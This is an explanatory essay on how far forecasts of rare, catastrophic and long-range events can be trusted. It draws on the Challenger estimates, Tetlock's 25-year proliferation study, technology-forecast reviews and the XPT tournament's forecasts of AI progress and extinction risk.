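Establishing the bias takes many outcomes, though. *Winning by Peeking* (2026) examined 178 resolved markets on the prediction market Polymarket. In the 160 with prices up to 55%, the prices implied that 60 events would happen, and 50 did. The paper concludes that the sample is consistent with the bias but too small to establish it. The average price in those 160 markets was about 38%, so they provide even less evidence about events with a 1% chance.

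Jeffrey Friedman, one of the researchers who tested the effects of rounding forecasts, told the US Holocaust Memorial Museum that precise numbers improved accuracy especially on very rare events such as mass atrocities. That's encouraging for early warning, but being able to tell 2% from 10% doesn't show that someone can tell one in ten thousand from one in a million.

### How the Space Shuttle tested two estimates

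Occasionally people disagree about a small risk and then run enough trials to find out who was closer. In January 1986 the Space Shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch, killing all seven people on board. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission that investigated, wrote in an appendix to its report that estimates at NASA of the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000 per flight. Working engineers gave the higher probabilities and management gave the lower ones.

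*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) points out that nobody had large statistical trials of the shuttle. Earlier flights of solid-fuel rockets did provide a reference class, and Feynman reported that 121 of nearly 2,900 had failed, or about 1 in 25. NASA officials objected that those rockets had carried no crew.

Space shuttles flew 24 times without a loss before the Challenger disaster. That record favoured management's estimate of a 1 in 100,000 chance of loss per flight over the engineers' estimate of 1 in 100, but only by about 1.3 to 1. With the loss on the 25th flight included, the record favoured the engineers' estimate by about 790 to 1.

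NASA flew the shuttle 135 times and lost a second one, Columbia, in 2003. The chance of exactly two losses in 135 flights is about 24% if the risk is 1 in 100, the engineers' figure, and about one in a million if it is 1 in 100,000, management's figure. The record is therefore about 260,000 times more likely under the engineers' figure. NASA redesigned the booster rockets after 1986, so the flights didn't all test the same machine, but no reasonable allowance for that could make management's figure plausible.

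The flights were much less useful for estimating the risk itself. With two losses in 135 flights, the 95% confidence interval for the risk per flight runs from about 0.2% to 5%. The flights could settle the argument only because the engineers' estimate was high enough to make losses likely. If one side had said 1 in 100,000 and the other 1 in 10 million, the most likely result would have been 135 safe flights, which would not have shown which estimate was better.

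The shuttle case is also well known because the shuttle failed. When managers give a very low estimate of a risk and nothing goes wrong, no commission investigates the estimate, so this case alone can't show how often such estimates are too low.

### From small events to large ones

Giant asteroid impacts are too rare for anyone to settle an argument about them by waiting for many to happen. Astronomers extrapolate from the small impacts they have observed, and whether that works depends on much more than the number of observations.

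The blogger titotal tries the same thing with terrorism in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*. Researchers who compiled more than 13,000 attacks over 50 years found that the frequency of attacks fell in a regular pattern, called a power law, as the number of deaths rose. If that pattern continued up to the whole human population, the chance that a terrorist attack would cause extinction in the next 50 years would be 3 in a billion.

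titotal advises readers not to take this number very seriously. The data cover about three orders of magnitude (factors of ten) in the number of deaths, and the extrapolation extends the line across another seven. A slight downward curve could make the answer a thousand times smaller. The slope also changed over the 50 years, with an exponent that varied between 1.5 and 3. Over seven orders of magnitude, changing the exponent by just 1 changes the answer ten-million-fold.

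Extrapolation is safer for asteroids because large and small ones obey the same laws of motion. Astronomers can also observe a particular asteroid's position and speed and calculate whether it's likely to hit the Earth. The damage can also be estimated to some extent. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, data from nuclear weapons tests, together with a few assumptions from physics, can be used to estimate how large an impact would have to be to throw up enough dust to darken the skies and cause global agriculture to collapse.

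We can use physics to estimate the chance of a dinosaur-killing asteroid heading for Earth, but, as titotal notes, we have no reliable data on whether humanity would manage to deflect it. Extrapolating from deaths caused by AI so far would probably give a very low chance of extinction, but that estimate would apply to today's systems, not the future ones people are worried about.

### When the calculation may be wrong

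A forecaster with a good physical model can report a risk far too small for any record to test. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, warn against adopting such a number directly. If a report says that the chance of a catastrophe is one in a billion, it has really given the chance of catastrophe assuming that its own argument is sound. The full probability is

**P(catastrophe) = P(catastrophe if the argument is sound) × P(sound) + P(catastrophe if it is flawed) × P(flawed)**

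In their example, the argument looks solid, so a reader gives it only a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed. If it is flawed, the reader puts the chance of catastrophe at only 1 in 1,000. The second term is then 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million. Adding the report's one in a billion barely changes the total, which is about a thousand times the risk in the report.

By the same formula, a little doubt should have greatly raised the NASA managers' estimate. If they had allowed a 10% chance that their reasoning was wrong and the engineers' 1 in 100 was right, their estimate should have risen from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 1,000.

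Doubts of this size are reasonable for published science. A study of the medical database MEDLINE, cited by Ord and colleagues, estimated that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Many flawed papers are never retracted, so the rate of serious flaws is probably higher.

An argument can fail because the theory is inadequate, the model applies it badly, or somebody makes a mistake in the calculations. Even easy calculations go wrong. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones. In a random sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of statistical results contained errors, mostly from rounding and copying. A bug in a search program in Java's standard libraries took nine years to find because it appeared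 only with very large lists.

The problem is most obvious with extremely small numbers. Before the Large Hadron Collider started, some people feared that it might create a black hole that would destroy the Earth. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ at a conference. If the argument behind such a figure has even a one in a billion chance of being seriously flawed, nearly all of the remaining risk comes from that chance, unless the danger would be almost as small even if the argument were flawed. Raising the calculated figure to 10⁻³⁰ would then make no practical difference.

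Doubt about an argument can lower or raise the probability it supports. When the original estimate is one in a billion, doubt can raise it much further than it can lower it. Doubt can lower a forecast of 99.9999% much further than it can raise it, and it makes hardly any difference to a forecast of 10%.

The method is weakest in estimating the chance of catastrophe if the argument is flawed. Researchers can count retractions and arithmetical errors, which gives them something like a track record for scientific arguments. They have no such record of how often catastrophe follows when a safety argument is wrong. Ord and colleagues chose 1 in 1,000 for illustration. If the right figure is one in a billion, because the feared event was very implausible to begin with, the safety report's estimate hardly needs to change. Their formula shows that a calculation can provide only limited reassurance,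 but it doesn't show how large the risk is.

Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar objection. They agree that forecasters should allow for errors in their models, but point out that no model can give the probability that it is itself wrong, so the final forecast must include a guess. A second argument can still reduce the problem. If two arguments for safety each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and the flaws are independent, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in a million.

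### One in fifty or one in thirty million?

So far this has assumed that forecasters know what they believe about small risks. The answers people give depend enormously on how somebody asks.

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), in which superforecasters and experts estimated the chance of human extinction. It also surveyed members of the public, who gave a median chance of 5% that humans would go extinct by 2100 and 2% that AI would cause it. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, describes what happened next in the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024).

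Researchers later showed the same group examples of events with known probabilities, such as the 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then asked for extinction risks in the form "1 in X". The median for extinction from any cause fell to 1 in 15 million. The median for extinction from AI fell from 2% to 1 in 30 million, a 600,000-fold drop.

Both the format and the examples changed between the surveys, so nobody can tell how much each contributed. titotal blames anchoring, the tendency to stay close to whatever numbers come to mind first, and suggests that it may have affected both surveys. "1 in X" reminds people of lotteries and lightning, while a request for a percentage makes them think of numbers between 1 and 100. The two medians are so far apart that at least one must be wrong by a factor of several hundred or more.

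The researchers then ran another survey without the least likely examples. Several people chose the lowest number on the new list. Karger says they may have been badly calibrated, or may just have meant that the risk was very low. In the second case, the number is closer to a verbal description than to a probability estimate. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, had a similar difficulty when a journalist asked her for the chance that AI would cause human extinction. She described herself as an optimist and said about 15%.

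titotal describes another way to overestimate a small risk, which is to mistake ignorance for a reason to avoid extreme numbers. Someone who knows nothing about volcanoes might feel that it would be arrogant to give less than a 5% chance of a giant eruption at Yellowstone in the next 50 years. The best scientific estimate, according to titotal, is about 1 in 14,000.

Asking for odds doesn't necessarily fix this. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) recommends frequencies for risks below 1%, because they avoid awkward decimals, but warns that people find it hard to compare "1 in 500" with "1 in 700". Some think the second risk is higher because 700 is the larger number.

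As of September 2024, nobody at the institute had repeated the experiment with superforecasters or experts. They have more practice with probabilities, so the effect on them should be smaller. But even an effect a thousand times smaller would change their estimates by a factor of 600.

Researchers can test which way of asking gets more accurate answers by using rare events whose frequency they know. In the interview, Karger asked Rodriguez for the chance that an American would die from a bee or wasp sting. She said below one in a million. After he told her the figure for lightning, she changed her answer to 1 in 70,000. Karger thought the right answer was about 1 in 50,000. His colleague Pavel Atanasov was running a larger experiment of this kind, and early results from a few hundred people suggested that some methods produced more accurate answers. Karger stressed that he didn't yet know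 whether the result would hold up.

Avital Morris (2023), in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, describes the institute's plans for other tests, which would check whether top forecasters contradict themselves about tiny probabilities and whether they are accurate in simulated worlds where the researchers know the true chances. People tend to ignore a very unlikely event until somebody asks about it, and then give it too much weight, so asking the question can distort the answer. A test with simulated worlds or bee stings could show that a forecaster understands small probabilities, but not that the forecaster knows how likely extinction is.

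### Disasters that leave no observers

Records of past disasters also can't include any that would have left nobody to compile them. Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom argued in *Anthropic Shadow* (2010) that this makes the worst catastrophes look rarer than they are. If an ancient asteroid impact had stopped humans from evolving, there would be no geologists to find the crater.

Suppose a huge catastrophe strikes 500 of 1,000 planets like Earth. Intelligent life later develops on only 50 of those 500, but on all 500 of the others. Observers then live on 550 planets, and 50 of these, or about 9%, have had the catastrophe. Observers who estimated the risk from the histories of inhabited planets would put it at about 9%, when it was 50%.

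The main objection is that survival is evidence of safety. If another 1,000 planets each face a risk of only 1%, 990 of them escape the catastrophe. An observer who finds no catastrophe in her planet's past, and doesn't know which group it belongs to, could be on any of the 990 surviving planets in the safe group or the 500 in the dangerous one. She should favour the safe group by about 2 to 1. An outsider who watched her planet from the beginning and saw no catastrophe would reach the same odds, so on this reasoning the bias disappears.

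A defender of the original argument can reply that she was bound to find herself on an inhabited planet, and should compare only those. In the safe group, 99.9% of inhabited planets have a clean history, compared with 91% in the dangerous group, so a clean history favours safety by only 1.1 to 1. The disagreement is therefore about whether observers may count their own existence as evidence. The philosopher John Leslie imagined a prisoner who survives a large firing squad. The prisoner could never have observed his own death, but he should still suspect that the marksmen missed on purpose. This supports the objection, although the prisoner existed before the shots and no human existed before most of the asteroids.

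Humans have survived for roughly 300,000 years. If we treat each year as an independent trial with the same risk, the rule of three puts the annual risk of extinction from natural causes below about 1 in 100,000. If Ćirković and his colleagues are right, the true risk could be higher. Even if they are wrong, the limit applies only to dangers that were present throughout that period, such as asteroids and volcanoes, and not to those created by later technology.

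## Does skill at short-range questions carry over to forecasts decades ahead?

Almost nobody has a scored record of forecasts made decades ahead, so someone who gives a probability for an event in 2050 can usually cite only a record on much shorter-range questions. Most of the Good Judgment Project's questions, for example, closed within six months.

Some of the project's questions stayed open for more than a year, so they provide a little evidence about longer-range forecasts. An unpublished report to IARPA, described by Open Philanthropy, measured how well forecasters distinguished events that happened from those that didn't, at different times before a question closed. About 375 days ahead, ordinary forecasters did roughly no better than chance. Superforecasters did substantially better than chance, and about as well as they did 125 days ahead. That's encouraging, but the 375-day forecasts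 could come only from these long questions, which may have been easier or harder than the rest.

### Up to five years ahead

Tetlock's 2005 study of political experts, *Expert Political Judgment*, used longer horizons, from 1 to 25 years. Each expert answered about 17 questions on each of four countries, two inside their speciality and two outside it. A typical question was whether economic growth would speed up, slow down or stay the same, and the expert gave a probability for each possibility. By 2005 only a few of the ten-year forecasts and none of the 25-year ones had come due, so the book's "long-term" results are mostly for three to five years ahead. Its "short-term" results are for one or two years ahead.

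Luke Muehlhauser, who wrote Open Philanthropy's review of long-range forecasting, went back to the study's figures and found a smaller decline in accuracy than he had assumed. People sometimes cite the study as showing that expert forecasts are no better than chance after five years, and Tetlock himself wrote after the study that accuracy "declined toward chance five years out".

| | Calibration error, 1–2 years | Calibration error, mostly 3–5 years | Discrimination, 1–2 years | Discrimination, mostly 3–5 years |
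|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts on their own subject | 0.023 | 0.026 | 0.027 | 0.021 |
| Non-experts | 0.024 | 0.020 | 0.023 | 0.021 |

A calibration error of 0.023 means that stated probabilities typically differed from actual frequencies by about 15 percentage points. At the longer horizon, this gap grew to about 16 points for experts and shrank slightly for non-experts. The experts' forecasts accounted for about 16% of the variation in outcomes one or two years ahead and about 13% at the longer horizon, so they kept most of their discrimination even though their accuracy fell towards chance.

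The short-term forecasts weren't very good, though. In Murphy's formula, a forecaster beats a constant forecast of the overall frequency only if discrimination is larger than calibration error. The experts beat the constant forecast by 0.004 in the short term and lost to it by 0.005 in the long term, while the non-experts were within 0.001 of it both times. Forecasts at both horizons contained real information, but miscalibration cancelled almost all of its benefit.

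The book can't settle whether anyone can forecast 10 or 25 years ahead, because it contains almost no results for those horizons.

### Twenty-five years ahead

By 2022 the deadlines for some of Tetlock's oldest questions had passed. *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) scored forecasts made by 13 people in 1988 and 34 in 1997. Both groups estimated the chance that various countries would openly become nuclear powers, as shown by a test explosion, within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also estimated the chances that borders would change or regions would break away.

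The researchers counted four of the 1988 forecasters and 11 of the 1997 forecasters as specialists in nuclear proliferation, and nine of the 1997 forecasters as specialists in borders and secession. They relied on what people said about their own careers and publications, without testing their expertise. Forecasters spent about a minute on each country and could answer only in multiples of 10%. Because most of the events were unlikely, 65% of all answers were zero.

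The table gives the average Brier scores. The "base rate" columns show what a forecaster would have scored by always forecasting the rate at which such changes turned out to happen. Nobody could have known that rate in advance.

| Years ahead | Nuclear: specialists | Nuclear: others | Nuclear: base rate | Borders: specialists | Borders: others | Borders: base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
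| 10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| 25 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.17 |

Specialists in proliferation clearly beat the other forecasters. The effect size was 0.40, meaning their average advantage was 0.40 times its standard deviation across questions. Specialists in borders did very slightly worse than the others, but the effect size was only 0.08, and the difference could easily be chance.

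The proliferation specialists gave high probabilities selectively. Over 25 years, they gave an average chance of 72% to the countries that went on to declare themselves nuclear powers and 9% to those that didn't. The other forecasters gave 52% and 13%. When specialists put a country's chance above 50%, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for the others. One specialist wrote in 1997 that India and Pakistan were on the verge of declaring themselves nuclear powers and that North Korea was 5 to 10 years away. India and Pakistan tested weapons in 1998, and North Korea followed in 2006.

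Errors grew with time on both subjects, but about 2.5 times as fast on borders. Tetlock and colleagues conclude that accuracy fell faster where expertise had given no advantage at short range. With only two subjects to compare, the evidence for this is only suggestive. Harder questions don't seem to explain the faster decline on borders, because the base-rate score rose by 0.08 between 5 and 25 years on both subjects. The proliferation specialists went from level with the base rate to well ahead of it, but at five years they had very little to get right, since only one of the 42 nuclear questions had the answer "yes".

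The evidence for the specialists' advantage is weaker than it looks from the statistics. The researchers treated the nuclear forecasts as 126 separate questions (42 cases at three horizons) and calculated that a gap this large would arise by chance less than once in a thousand times. But the answer was "yes" for only 10 of the 126, all from India, Pakistan and North Korea. Five of those came from Pakistan's tests, which counted at several horizons and for both groups of forecasters, and Pakistan tested only after India had. The effective sample size is therefore far below 126, and a few different decisions by Pakistan or North Korea could have changed the scores a lot.

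Tetlock and colleagues calculated how the specialists' advantage would have changed under some alternative histories. It would have been slightly larger, at 0.43, if Iran had acquired nuclear weapons by 2022, and 0.36 if Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Libya had also acquired them.

In 1997 the specialists put the chance of a nuclear war by 2007 at 5% on average, while the others put it at 13%. No war happened, so the specialists scored better, but that one outcome favours 5% over 13% by only about 1.1 to 1. A war by 2007 would have left the specialists with a worse Brier score than the others, 0.85 against 0.73. For the century up to 2097, the two groups gave nearly the same chance of nuclear war, 40% and 42%, so knowing which group had the better record wouldn't help anyone choose between their forecasts.

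### Choosing questions that change slowly

The researchers chose subjects on which long-range forecasting had a chance of success. They wanted changes that happened in 5% to 25% of cases over 25 years, and left out questions such as who would be US president 25 years later. They admit to "loading the methodological dice" by asking easy questions in a calm period of history.

Slow change helps forecasters in two ways. First, most of the answers are "no", so someone who knows nothing about the nuclear questions can get a 25-year Brier score of 0.12 by saying 0% every time, though the specialists did much better, at 0.05. Second, and more importantly, the causes of slow changes are often visible years ahead. Building a bomb takes a long time and requires a weapons programme, and in 1997 specialists knew which countries had one. A forecaster asked in 1997 who would win an election in 2022 would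 have had no comparable evidence.

The study therefore shows that people can forecast some political events 25 years ahead, which some sceptics had called impossible. It can't show how many subjects are like nuclear proliferation, because the researchers didn't pick their subjects at random. Specialists had an advantage on only one of the two slow-moving subjects.

The specialists did better on nuclear proliferation than on border changes, and Tetlock and colleagues think this may be because the science is better developed. Physics and engineering determine what a country needs to build a bomb, while political scientists have no comparable account of what makes borders change. The rushed conditions are a less convincing explanation, since the proliferation specialists worked under them too.

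Long-range forecasts can also go wrong through bad arithmetic. If the risk of an event stays the same and each period is independent, then

**Chance over T periods = 1 − (1 − chance in one period)ᵀ**

If the risk stays constant, a forecaster who gives a country a 20% chance of acquiring the bomb within five years should say 36% for ten years (1 − 0.8²) and 67% for 25 years (1 − 0.8⁵). Most people who started at 10% or more raised their forecasts by less than this. They may have stuck too closely to their first number or expected the risk to fall. The paper says proliferation specialists followed the formula more closely, but its regression found no significant difference between specialists and others.

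The researchers also fitted curves to the scores at 5, 10 and 25 years and extended them. On these curves, forecasts about borders become no better than a constant forecast of 50% soon after 50 years, while the proliferation specialists continue to do better than that for a century. Each curve is based on only three horizons, and a constant 50% is a very weak baseline for events that usually don't happen.

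### Why old predictions teach so little

A new study of 25-year forecasts would take 25 years, so Muehlhauser looked for old forecasts he could check immediately. Governments, companies and futurists have published thousands, but he found it hard to learn much from any of the collections.

Many long-range forecasts are too vague to score, like the 1964 forecast of "high-IQ machines". Even precise forecasts can be impossible to check if nobody kept the right statistics. A 1967 forecast predicted how many Americans would be aged 14 and over in 2000. When researchers tried to check it, they found two sources that disagreed substantially, and one of them counted only people aged 15 and over.

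Old forecasters also rarely said how confident they were, so nobody can measure their calibration. There is usually no baseline, such as a poll of ordinary educated people at the time, to show whether the predictions were easy. The forecasters often had little reason to try hard. Muehlhauser found that the people who made or paid for even the most prominent long-range studies seem never to have checked the forecasts.

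Open Philanthropy paid for a study, Mullins (2018), *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, that set out to verify at least 400 old forecasts. Its results depend heavily on its scoring method, which treated every forecast as a claim about when something would first happen. One forecast from 1975 correctly described the antennas that deep-space communication stations would have in 1985, but the study marked it wrong because the stations already had them in 1972. Another, from 1978, predicted that 55.2% of Canadian women of working age would be employed in 1990. The actual figure was 58.5%, but the study counted the forecast as a miss because employment had already reached 55% in 1985. Muehlhauser advises against drawing major conclusions from the study.

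### How often technology forecasts come true

Other researchers have reported success rates of 14% to 76% for technology forecasts. Much of the difference comes from what they count as success.

Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, looked at whether events happened when forecasters said they would. They allowed an error of 30% of the forecast's horizon in either direction, so a prediction made in 1990 for the year 2000 was a success if the event happened between 1997 and 2003. About 38% of forecasts for the next five or ten years succeeded, but only 14% of those for 11 years or more. The fall is striking because the rule is more generous to longer forecasts. A 20-year forecast can be six years out and still count. (The study left out forecasts of more than 20 years as outliers, so even its long-range group says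 nothing about forecasts of 30 or 40 years.)

*Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20-30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) reports a much higher figure, an average score of 0.76. It covers 81 predictions about land warfare in 2020, taken from five sources published between 1991 and 2000, including a novel. Ten senior US Army scientists judged whether each predicted technology existed. A prediction was fully correct if anyone in the world had built and tested a working system, put one on sale or used one experimentally, and assessors could also give partial credit.

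By this standard, a forecast for 2020 counts as a success if the technology appeared in 2003, whereas Fye and colleagues would have counted it as a miss because the technology arrived too early. Forecasters may therefore be much better at predicting whether a technology will exist by some distant date than when it will arrive. Similarly, Fye and colleagues found that methods relying on experts produced the most predictions that eventually came true, while quantitative methods were best at timing.

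The 0.76 is still hard to interpret. Nearly all of the 81 predictions were that something would exist, so someone who predicted that every idea in the military magazines of the 1990s would be realized might have scored about as well. Kott and Perconti also removed the forecasters' caveats, turning statements that a technology might be available if research went well into statements that it would be available. This makes the forecasters look bolder than they were and removes the only information about how confident they felt.

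They also didn't count important technologies that nobody had predicted, and they call this gap perhaps a "far more profound limitation". An army could correctly predict nine new weapons and still lose to a tenth that it didn't foresee. Scoring a list of predictions, however carefully, can't show which technologies the list left out.

In several studies, forecasts about information technology were more accurate than forecasts about other technologies. The 1990s predictions about sensors, communications and other information technology scored 0.87, while those about weapons, armour and vehicles scored 0.65. In *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (Albright 2002), a panel rated 100 innovations that the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener had called "very likely" in 1967 to arrive by 2000. The panel judged fewer than half of the predictions good and timely, which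 suggests that Kahn and Wiener were overconfident. However, about 80% of those in computing and communications were correct. Widespread use of computers by business was among the best-rated predictions, and human hibernation was among the worst.

Albright's explanation is that computers had already been getting steadily cheaper and more powerful by 1967, so forecasters had a trend to extend. They had no such trend for human hibernation. This fits the results on nuclear weapons, where specialists also had something visible to follow. Forecasters can do well over decades by following a process already under way, if it continues.

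### Three gaps between a short record and a distant forecast

Suppose a superforecaster with an excellent record on questions about ceasefires and elections, most of them looking a few months ahead, gives a probability for an event in 2050. Her skill might not carry over because the horizon is longer, because the subject is different, or because the world has changed so much that the things she learned to look for no longer matter. If a listener thinks her skill has an 80% chance of carrying over despite each of these differences, and treats them as independent, it has only a 51% chance of carrying over despite all three (0.8³).

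The effect of a longer horizon has the most evidence. Political experts lost some, but not most, of their discrimination when the horizon grew from one or two years to three to five, and the proliferation specialists outperformed other forecasters at every horizon up to 25 years. *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?* (Prieto 2022) found no clear relationship between horizon and accuracy in forecasts by Open Philanthropy's staff, but the staff chose their own questions, and only 13% of their forecasts had horizons of four years or more. So a longer horizon doesn't necessarily eliminate skill, at least when the subject stays the same.

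The evidence about changing subjects is mostly short-range. Tetlock's experts did about as well outside their specialities as inside them, which could mean that skill transfers easily between political subjects or that they had little skill to transfer. At 25 years, the only clear advantage belonged to people who knew about nuclear weapons programmes. A superforecaster's record on ceasefires doesn't show that she has such knowledge, although she might be good at acquiring it. The 25-year study can't say how she would have done, because its non-specialists were well-educated generalists whom nobody had selected for accuracy. (The organisers of the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament wanted to look for a link between short-range accuracy and long-range forecasts, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk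 forecasting tournament?*, but its most distant questions are still open.)

We have the least evidence about forecasts that span a major change in the world. The 1988 forecasts came closest to testing this, because the Soviet Union collapsed three years later. But only 13 people made them, four of them specialists, and the published scores pool them with the 1997 forecasts. The list of countries was also out of date by the end of 1991. It didn't include Ukraine or Kazakhstan, which became independent that year with Soviet nuclear weapons on their territory, so even perfect answers in 1988 would not have covered them. The researchers added both countries in 1997.

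Tetlock and colleagues raise the possibility that the best forecasters in calm periods are the most vulnerable to error when conditions change, because people who do well by assuming steady risks may be badly wrong if those risks suddenly rise. If so, a short-range record would help people choose good forecasters while conditions are stable, but could lead them to choose the wrong ones when change is coming.

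## How have forecasts of AI turned out so far?

AI has changed quickly since 2022, and several groups had made numerical forecasts of the change. The largest collection comes from the XPT, the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament on existential risks, which ran from June to October 2022. Participants last revised their forecasts a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

### How the XPT worked

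The tournament had 169 participants. A 2025 post by the Forecasting Research Institute lists 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, while an earlier post, *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*, lists 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. The institute also counts 172 questions, while Matt Clancy's *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) gives 59, probably because many questions asked for forecasts at several dates.

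Every participant estimated the chances of global catastrophe and human extinction by 2030, 2050 and 2100. They also answered a random selection of shorter-range questions, such as how much the most expensive AI training run would cost by 2024. They worked alone in the first stage, then joined separate teams of superforecasters and experts in the second. In the third stage the organisers merged the teams so that superforecasters and experts had to argue with each other, and in the fourth each team read other teams' forecasts. Participants could revise their forecasts at every stage and had to explain them. They could win cash prizes for writing explanations that teammates found useful and for accurately predicting what other participants would forecast (the next section covers that method).

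Ezra Karger of the institute gave the main results for AI in the interview that Rodriguez and Harris published.

| Median forecast | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Year by which advanced AI exists | 2060 | 2046 |
| Year by which an AI has written three *New York Times* bestsellers | 2050 | 2038 |
| Chance that world output grows more than 15% in a year, before 2100 | 2–3% | 25% |
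| Chance that AI kills over 10% of humanity within five years, by 2100 | 2% | 12% |
| Chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially changed the other's views during four months of argument.

The medians may not represent experts or superforecasters in general. According to readers' comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. About 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members worry about AI, and this difference could have raised the experts' estimates. But Karger points out that the most worried experts may have been too busy working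 on the risks to join, and three superforecasters told him they wouldn't take part because they thought the experts were wrong.

### The first 38 results

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. Four of these were about how well AI systems would do on particular tests. Three covered MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems; MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on dozens of academic subjects; and QuALITY, a set of questions about long passages of text. The fourth was about when an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025.

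The Forecasting Research Institute reports how much probability each group had given to what happened.

| Test | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Mathematical Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups expected slower progress than they got, and the superforecasters were further out on every test.

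By contrast, both groups overestimated progress in climate technology. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million.

The experts therefore predicted more technological progress than the superforecasters in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. The AI experts may have known something the superforecasters didn't, or people who work on a technology may tend to expect a lot from it. In the second case, the AI experts would have been more accurate in these years even without special insight into the pace of AI. Four AI tests and two climate questions are too few to tell which explanation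 is right.

Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and domain experts were almost equally accurate. The best and worst groups of participants were 0.18 standard deviations apart, a gap that chance could easily explain. Superforecasters and experts both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

However, neither group's members beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of everybody's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but there was only weak evidence that even this median beat the no-change rule, and none that it beat the trend rule.

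The simple rules did well partly because many questions asked about unlikely events, which didn't happen, or about things that change slowly. A rule of "no change" failed to predict AI's gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad, since no AI was close to one in 2022. The overall scores are a poor guide to whom to trust on AI because they mix a few questions on which the world changed fast with many on which it hardly changed.

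### Four surprises with one cause

If the four AI results had been independent, they would be strong evidence in the experts' favour, by about 65 to 1. Multiplying each group's probabilities for those results gives about 1 in 500 for the experts and about 1 in 32,000 for the superforecasters.

But the results weren't independent. Suppose that in 2022 there were two possible futures, one with slow AI progress and one with fast progress, and that all four results were certain to happen if progress was fast and certain not to happen otherwise. A forecaster who gave the fast future a 10% chance would then have given each result 10%, and would also have given 10% to all four happening together. A forecaster who gave it 25% would have been ahead by only 2.5 to 1, however many tests the organisers had included. Real progress on different tests isn't tied together quite so tightly, so the four results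 are worth somewhat more than one, but probably not much more. (In the terms used earlier for elections, their effective sample size is close to one.)

Forecasts for MATH, MMLU and QuALITY may all have been too low because forecasters underestimated spending on training. Larger training runs tend to improve AI systems on many tests at once. Superforecasters expected the most expensive run by 2024 to cost $35 million, and AI experts expected about $65 million. By September 2024, Karger thought both figures would prove too low. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* compares the participants' forecasts of spending growth with estimates by Epoch, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI. Superforecasters expected growth of 6% to 11% a year and experts expected 6% to 20%, while Epoch's estimates ran from 34% to 91%.

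According to the same comparison, few AI specialists answered some of these questions, so an "expert" forecast of spending comes partly from people who study other risks.

### Accuracy and fear of extinction

The institute found that the correlations between XPT participants' short-range accuracy and their estimates of the various long-term risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. Participants' accuracy therefore didn't suggest whether to believe the high or the low estimates of extinction risk.

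This null result rules out less than it seems to. With 169 people, chance alone can easily produce a correlation of up to about 0.15 in either direction. Luck in the accuracy scores also hides part of any real relationship:

**Observed correlation ≈ true correlation × √(surviving share)**

The surviving share is the part of a leader's advantage that would persist on new questions. If people's true accuracy on yes-or-no questions varied by about five percentage points, as in the earlier example, 38 independent questions would give a surviving share of about 28%. Correlated questions would lower it, perhaps to 20%. At 20%, a true correlation of 0.3 between skill and low estimates of risk would appear as about 0.13, too small to distinguish from zero, whereas a true correlation of 0.8 would appear as about 0.36, large enough to notice.

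The results are evidence against the claim that the best forecasters nearly all agree about extinction. They don't rule out a modest link between short-range accuracy and views on extinction, and they don't show that skill at short-range questions is irrelevant. They are an even weaker test of whether people who foresaw AI progress were more worried about it, because most of the 38 questions weren't about AI.

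Before the outcomes were known, Karger expected them to be inconclusive. He had compared the third of participants most worried about AI with the third least worried, and their forecasts for the next few years were much the same. Outcomes can't show which of two groups is more accurate if both made the same forecasts.

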